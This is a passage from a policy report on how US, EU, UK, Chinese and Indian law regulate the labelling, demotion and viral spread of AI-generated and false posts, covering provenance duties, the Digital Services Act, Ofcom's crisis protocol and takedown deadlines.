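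A law could instead require platforms to demote all posts made entirely with AI, whether true or false. Legislators could argue that the law regulates how people make posts, regardless of what the posts say. But it would still override platforms' ranking choices, and it would restrict harmless posts along with deceptive ones. It would probably fail even under intermediate scrutiny.

### A duty to preserve and display provenance data

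California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires the makers of popular generative AI systems to embed provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer a free detection tool. AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed the start of those duties to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms that begin on 1 January 2027.

The platform duties cover social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must check files for provenance data that follows a widely used standard, tell users when reliable data shows that a file came from AI or a camera, and let users inspect the data. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip the data. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

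The ban on stripping provenance data is probably the easiest part to defend. It regulates what a platform does to a file, whatever the file shows, and doesn't require the platform to endorse anything. The duty to display the data is harder to defend because it makes the platform communicate a particular fact. The Ninth Circuit treated a requirement to hide like counts as content-based, and platforms could argue that this duty is too.

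The state would defend a notice requirement under *Zauderer*, because a notice that a file carries a signed record from an AI tool is factual and does not say that the post is misleading. Under AB 853 the platform passes on information that is already in the file, whereas a duty to label "deceptive" posts would make it take a position on what is deceptive. The notice must also be accurate. If the law made platforms label posts using an unreliable detector, they could reasonably object that it forced them to make false statements about their users.

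Section 230 also creates some uncertainty here, since Mendez's ruling on AB 2655 covered labels as well as removal. But AB 853 punishes a platform for failing to handle and display data properly, and a platform can comply while leaving even the most harmful post online. This makes it easier to argue that the state is not treating the platform as the post's publisher.

### A duty to publish reach data and run experiments

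A law could require platforms to publish how many people saw their most viral posts, how quickly those posts spread, and what share of their views came from recommendations. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill that was last introduced in 2023 and expired with that Congress, would have authorised rules on disclosing data about widely viewed content and given approved researchers access to other data.

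Courts have not always allowed laws to require factual reporting. SB 976 originally required companies to publish yearly figures on how many minors used their services and how many had parental consent for the restricted feeds. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) blocked that requirement along with some other parts of the law, and California did not appeal that part of the ruling.

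A law that requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions is at greater legal risk than one that only requires them to report numbers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, so it applied strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce those parts. A law on reporting reach should therefore require platforms to count all posts above a fixed audience size and let researchers decide which ones were false.

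Mandatory experiments would interfere more with the service itself. A government order to demote political posts for a random tenth of a platform's users would dictate an editorial choice, even if only temporarily. An order to show a random group of users a neutral prompt before they share any post would be easier to defend, although it would still require the platform to display a message.

The least intrusive option would be to require platforms to disclose the results of experiments they already run. Facebook's test of its COVID-19 notice, for example, measured both what people saw and what they shared. Results like these would help the government show that a later friction rule was effective and no broader than necessary. But this requirement might make companies avoid experiments that could embarrass them.

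### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

State laws such as AB 853 face political as well as legal threats. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including those that might force AI developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

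California's provenance requirements could face a challenge on that ground. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the federal government would have to persuade a court or get Congress to act. Laws about sharing in general, such as a forwarding cap, are less open to this challenge because they apply whether or not anyone used AI.

Congress could replace the state rules with a national provenance or friction law, written so that Section 230 did not block it. The First Amendment would still apply, so a federal order to demote AI-generated falsehoods would be just as vulnerable to a constitutional challenge as a California one.

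## What do regulators in Europe, Britain and Asia already require?

None of the main laws in the EU, Britain, China or India requires platforms to cap sharing or to pause every fast-spreading post. The EU requires the largest platforms to assess how their services spread harmful material and to reduce the risks they find. It also requires platforms to tell authors when they demote a post for breaking a rule. Britain is adding crisis plans and a measure to keep suspected illegal posts out of children's feeds. China and India rely mainly on compulsory labels, and India also sets removal deadlines of two or three hours.

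European governments can restrict speech based on its content more freely than the US Constitution allows American governments to. The European Convention on Human Rights permits such restrictions, provided that the law is clear and the restriction is proportionate.

### How the Digital Services Act reaches lawful posts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms handle what people post, but leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission enforces these duties, while national authorities supervise smaller platforms. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of the largest services, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

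Article 34 requires the companies on that list to assess the risks their services create, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health and children. Each company has to consider how its ranking software contributes to them, and whether people could manipulate the service with fake or automated accounts.

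A lawful post can add to these risks. A fabricated video of a candidate fainting may be legal, but if thousands of fake accounts push it into people's feeds the night before a vote, it creates an election risk that the platform has to address. The platform can leave the video online and act against the fake accounts, rank the video lower or add the missing label.

Article 35 lists measures a company might take, such as changing the design of its service or adapting its recommendations. Another is to prominently mark deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, and to give users an easy way to flag them. The company chooses which measures to use, so Article 35 doesn't oblige every large platform to label every deepfake. The measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and the company must consider their effect on fundamental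 rights.

The Commission's 2024 election guidelines are more specific. They recommend that large platforms limit how far their recommendations amplify deceptive AI-generated content about elections, reduce the prominence of posts that fact-checkers have rated false, and prompt users to check accuracy before they share. A platform can use other measures if it can show that they work as well. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* concerns a new version that deals with generative AI and information manipulation.

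Article 36 gives the Commission an emergency power, which legislators added after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health across a significant part of the EU, the Commission can order the largest platforms to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to act if they are. A board of national regulators must first recommend the order. It can last three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The platform chooses the measures, so it could respond with a temporary sharing cap or a circuit breaker, but the Commission couldn't require either.

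### A choice of feeds

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main factors behind their recommendations and why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone wants.

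An unprofiled feed is of little use if people can't find it or keep it on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram hid this feed and kept returning people to the default. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve the user's choice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, has since given all platforms similar advice. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), it advises them to present the options equally, not to nudge people towards profiling, and to stop collecting data for profiling while the unprofiled feed is on.

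Articles 27 and 38 give people more control over what they see, but any effect on virality depends on which unprofiled feed the platform builds. A feed that shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first, stops posts from spreading through recommendations. A feed of the most popular posts in the country also avoids profiling, but it favours posts that are already spreading fast. TikTok's unprofiled feed works roughly like this.

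### The duty to explain a demotion

Article 17 is the EU's main rule on shadow banning. When a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms, it must tell the author by the time the restriction starts. This applies to demotion as well as removal. The notice must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule in question, whether software was involved, and how to appeal. Platforms don't have to send a notice when they restrict deceptive bulk advertising.

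The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't decide the complaint by software alone. Authors can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding. The smallest platforms have to give reasons but don't have to offer this complaints system.

A Dutch case illustrates the duty. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher who paid for a premium account on X, posted about an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse material. X's systems wrongly linked the post to child exploitation, and X made his account harder to find in search without telling him. He learned of it from other people and got only vague replies when he asked X to explain.

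In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by not giving Mekić proper reasons, and Article 12, which requires a way to contact the company that doesn't rely only on automated tools. X argued that its contract allowed it to limit users' access to its features, but the court found that term unfair. In a related case, the same court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, which gave him further rights under data protection law. The EDPB doesn't rule out that a recommender system's choice of what to show someone could also count as such a decision if the consequences are serious.

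Mekić had acquaintances who noticed that something was wrong, and the time and expertise to take X to court. Most users don't have these advantages.

The duty also has a large gap, because it covers only restrictions that enforce the law or the platform's terms. A platform doesn't have to explain why a post sinks if the reason is that its software predicts few people will like it. If a platform halves the weight of reshares for everybody, thousands of posts lose part of their audience and nobody gets a notice. That is reasonable for a change that treats all posts alike, but less so for one that singles out a subject, as when Instagram stopped recommending political posts by default in 2024. Authors are entitled to a notice if a rule like that enforces the platform's terms, which is debatable. Snapchat's refusal to recommend videos made wholly with AI raises the same question.

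### Enforcement of the DSA

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine, €120 million, to X in December 2025, two years after opening the investigation. It fined X for the misleading design of its paid blue ticks, its poor advertisement archive and its obstruction of researchers' access to data. None of these concerns ranking, although outsiders can hardly measure reach without data.

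The Commission has also opened investigations that directly concern how content spreads. Its 2023 investigation of X covered illegal content and the effectiveness of Community Notes. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to X's move to a recommender system based on Grok. In December 2024 it began investigating whether TikTok had done enough about manipulation of its recommendations, shortly after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election.

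The Commission has come closest to demanding friction in another TikTok case, about compulsive use. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, and suggested that the company phase out infinite scrolling, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system. Those steps would reduce how much people watch, so viral fakes would presumably lose some views along with other content.

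### What the AI Act adds

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, regulates those who make synthetic content more than the platforms that carry it. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form, as reliably as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For obvious satire or fiction, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

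The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that also banned nudification tools, gave providers of systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The August and September audits of platform labelling therefore took place during the transition, and the next audits may find more files with usable marks.

Article 50 will leave two gaps. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, some of whom post convincing fakes. It also doesn't require platforms to read the marks or keep them in the file. California will require both from January 2027. The DSA could fill the second gap for the largest platforms, since the Commission could decide that a company that strips marks from files hasn't done enough about deepfakes. But that would take an investigation, and the X case took two years.

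### Britain's rule for suspected illegal posts

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. Ofcom publishes codes of recommended measures, and a platform that follows a code counts as complying with the duties that code covers. Platforms may also comply by other methods.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed something close to a circuit breaker, but triggered by signs that a post might be illegal instead of by how fast it was spreading. As the lawyer Graham Smith (2025) describes the proposal in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, platforms would keep such a post out of recommendation feeds until moderators had decided that it was legal. People could presumably still find the post through its author.

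On 16 November 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend a narrower version, which covers only children's feeds, according to its *Online Safety* (2026). Platforms must keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm material out of those feeds, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). Ofcom also dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection, saying it had high confidence only in tools that detect images of child sexual abuse.

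The measure isn't in force yet. Ian Murray, the responsible minister, laid it before Parliament on the day Ofcom announced it. Murray (2026) explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom issues the measure, and it takes effect 21 days later. Martin expects that to happen in February 2027.

Limiting the rule to children makes mistakes less harmful, but the rule will hardly slow a post's overall spread. If children account for a tenth of a post's recommended views, keeping it out of their feeds leaves the other nine tenths untouched. The protected group may soon shrink, because the government plans to ban under-16s from social media. On platforms covered by the ban, the rule would then mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds.

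The speed of review matters a great deal for the affected posts. If moderators take two days to clear a lawful post on a platform where posts have a half-life of 20 hours, the post loses 81% of the attention it would have received from children's recommendations. A classifier could easily flag a lawful post about recovering from self-harm, even though the post may be meant for teenagers.

### Southport and the crisis protocol

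On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people online were circulating an invented name for the killer and claiming that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He was born in Cardiff. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name on X, from over 18,000 accounts, by the following afternoon, and found that X had shown it to users as a trending topic. Rioters then attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers in several towns. The Independent's *Stop spreading illegal content during terror attacks, social media giants told* (2026) also links the violence to the false claims about the attacker's identity.

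Ofcom announced on 9 June 2026 that platforms should have a plan ready for a crisis. Its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional event that poses a serious threat to the public in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have resulted from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content on the service. The illegal content covered is terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, and foreign interference. On services that children use, abusive, hateful and violent content also counts. A local emergency can qualify, as can an event abroad that endangers people in Britain. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) gives a livestreamed terrorist attack as an example of an event that causes a surge in such content.

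The measure covers services of any size at high risk of one of these harms, and large services at medium risk. Ofcom included small services because some play an outsized role in a crisis.

Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), each of these services should have a written internal protocol that sets out:

- the warning signs of a crisis, and how the company will monitor and update them
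- a crisis team that includes sufficiently senior people
- the systems and processes the company will use to manage the increase in illegal content
- how it will deploy the team and those systems as soon as reasonably practicable

The warning signs could be information from the police, news reports, alerts from other platforms or a jump in user complaints. Large services should also open a direct line for the police during a crisis.

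The emergency arrangements should stop when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The company then records its key decisions and assesses whether the protocol worked. It doesn't have to publish the protocol or the assessment, though Ofcom can ask for the assessment. If the problem lasts longer than 90 days, the company should deal with it through ordinary moderation.

In Britain, the platform decides whether a crisis has begun, whereas under Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act the Commission does. The British government can have Ofcom order platforms to state publicly how they are responding to a threat to public safety. A platform should consider such a notice when deciding whether there is a crisis, but the notice doesn't determine the answer.

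Ofcom's estimates for the protocol, staff training, the police line and the final assessment add up to about £14,000 to £47,000 for a large service that goes through one crisis. The cost is low because the measure requires platforms to build very little. Ofcom's examples of possible responses are moving or adding moderators, updating their guidance, searching for keywords, using detection software, and having people look through trending or viral posts. These help platforms find and judge content, but none of them limits sharing or slows a post while someone checks it. The list is open-ended, so a platform could add its own temporary cap on sharing.

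The reason to want an automatic cap on resharing is speed. Suppose a platform needs two hours to recognise a crisis and assemble its team, and another hour to find and remove a post that went up at the start. If the post's half-life is about 80 minutes, as in one estimate for tweets, it will have had 79% of its views by the time it is removed. A cap triggered by the warning signs could prevent some of those views.

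A larger limitation is that the protocol doesn't cover lawful misinformation. Several organisations asked Ofcom to include it, and to extend the definition of a crisis to pandemics and environmental disasters. Ofcom replied that this would go beyond its powers, because the Act lets it write codes only about illegal content and content harmful to children. In Britain it is a crime to knowingly send a false message in order to cause serious enough harm, but many people who repeated the invented name in 2024 probably believed it. The protocol would therefore not cover most of the rumours that made people angry enough to try to burn down a hotel, although it would cover posts urging them to do so.

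Britain encourages some friction aimed at false claims, but only as advice. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the recommendations in Ofcom's *How to Promote Media Literacy*, published in June 2026, include prompts to question the accuracy of information, explanations of why a post appears in a feed, and AI labels.

The government laid the crisis measures before Parliament on 18 June 2026, under the same 40-day procedure. The amendments on hash matching went to Parliament on 1 June and took effect on 30 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft consolidated illegal content codes of practice*. On a similar timetable, the crisis measures would have taken effect in the autumn. In its November statement, Ofcom said it had accelerated the crisis measures but did not say when they took effect.

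### Labels and deadlines in China and India

China and India place duties on everyone who handles a synthetic file, including the platform.

| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026 (AI Act, Article 50) | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Company that provides the AI tool | Machine-readable mark | Visible or audible label in many cases, plus metadata | Visible or audible label, plus permanent metadata where feasible |
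| Person who posts the file | Must disclose deepfakes, if acting professionally | Must declare AI-generated content | Must declare realistic AI content on large platforms |
| Platform | The largest may have to mark deepfakes to reduce risk | Must check files and label them | Large platforms must check declarations and label content |
| Removal deadline in these rules | None | None | Three hours after an official order, two for intimate images |

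China's rules, unusually, require the label to reflect how sure the platform is that content is AI-generated. If a file's metadata records that AI made it, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has neither but detects traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or provide tools for doing so.

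This addresses a problem in Western labelling, where a detector's guess can look the same as a signed record. But the "suspected" label could also discredit genuine footage of, say, a protest or a factory accident, some of which Chinese authorities have an interest in discrediting. The metadata identifies the AI service and gives each item a number, which may help officials trace who made it. The labelling rules don't need their own removal deadline, because China's Cybersecurity Law already requires platforms to stop transmitting banned information as soon as they discover it.

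India's rules cover synthetic audio, images and video that depict a person or event convincingly enough to seem real. Routine editing is exempt. The government dropped a draft requirement that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled or unlawful synthetic content through can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post.

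The same amendments give platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a court or government order to remove unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI. For complaints about nudity, sexual images or impersonation, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. Indian officials argued that a 36-hour limit was too slow to stop content going viral.

They were right about the delay, but how much it helps to cut the deadline from 36 hours to three depends on the platform. Suppose an order arrives six hours after a post goes up. On Instagram, where attention to a post has a half-life of 20 hours, removal at the three-hour deadline prevents 73% of the post's total attention, compared with 23% at the 36-hour deadline. On X, where the half-life is 80 minutes, removal at the three-hour deadline prevents less than 1%.

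A three-hour deadline also leaves platforms little time to check whether an order is lawful. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that such deadlines rule out meaningful human review and push platforms towards automatic removal. Since November 2025, the government's orders have had to come from senior officials and state the legal basis and the exact content concerned. These requirements make careless orders less likely, but they don't give the person who posted the content a hearing before it is removed.

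Compared with these deadlines, the labels are a mild measure, since they leave posts online and seem to reduce sharing only slightly.

### Do these duties threaten lawful speech?

Critics in Europe worry less about orders to delete particular posts than about duties so vague that companies restrict too much. The DSA doesn't define how large a "negative effect" on public debate has to be before a platform must act. A cautious company will err toward quietly demoting too much, because that mostly brings complaints from individual users, while doing too little risks a fine of 6% of its turnover.

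In Britain, Ofcom calls some of its proposals "principles-based", meaning that platforms work out for themselves how to meet general criteria. Smith argues that human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear and certain, and that users can't predict what a platform will suppress if the regulator hasn't specified it.

Ofcom argues that the crisis measures won't directly harm free expression, because the same flexibility lets each company decide how to moderate and how to balance speed against accuracy. It admits that some companies may choose speed and remove lawful posts, including political and religious speech. It considers a higher error rate in a crisis likely to be proportionate, since crises are rare and the danger may be grave. This argument is fair for a few days of riots but weaker for a protocol that stays active for 90 days. It also depends on companies not declaring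 crises too readily.

The DSA partly addresses the concern that platforms will suppress lawful speech. Platforms must assess risks to free expression, so a company that demotes lawful posts indiscriminately may also be in breach. The Act bans general obligations to monitor what users post, and it entitles users to reasons when their posts are restricted and a way to appeal. These protections work best for individual decisions. A user whose audience shrinks because a platform has adjusted its ranking to satisfy the Commission has no decision to appeal against.

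Pressure on reach can be harder to contest than a takedown order. Under the DSA, an order to remove illegal content has to identify the content, cite the law and explain how to challenge the order. Regulators can discuss risk with a platform without doing any of this. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, wrote to Elon Musk just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, and warned him about the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said that Breton hadn't cleared the letter with its president. Breton published the letter, so people could argue about it, but other exchanges take place in private. In 2025 the US House Judiciary Committee obtained material from a closed Commission workshop for platforms, in which the phrase "we need to take back our country" appeared in a scenario about illegal hate speech. The Commission rejects the committee's charge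 of censorship and maintains that the DSA doesn't require platforms to remove lawful content, but this doesn't settle how often the Commission encourages platforms to demote such content.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits and to publish their risk assessments and the measures they took. But they publish months after the events and may leave out confidential information. Britain's crisis protocols can stay private, except for what Ofcom requests.

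In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) describes British supporters of the Act who think Ofcom is too slow and timid, as well as critics who object to over-removal and to the burden on small, low-risk forums. Ofcom replies to the supporters that it has to consult, gather evidence and take account of human rights law. Those steps delay protection, but they also give the public a chance to object before a rule takes effect. After nearly 17 months of this process, Ofcom narrowed its recommender measure to cover only children, so it intrudes much less on adults' speech than the original proposal.
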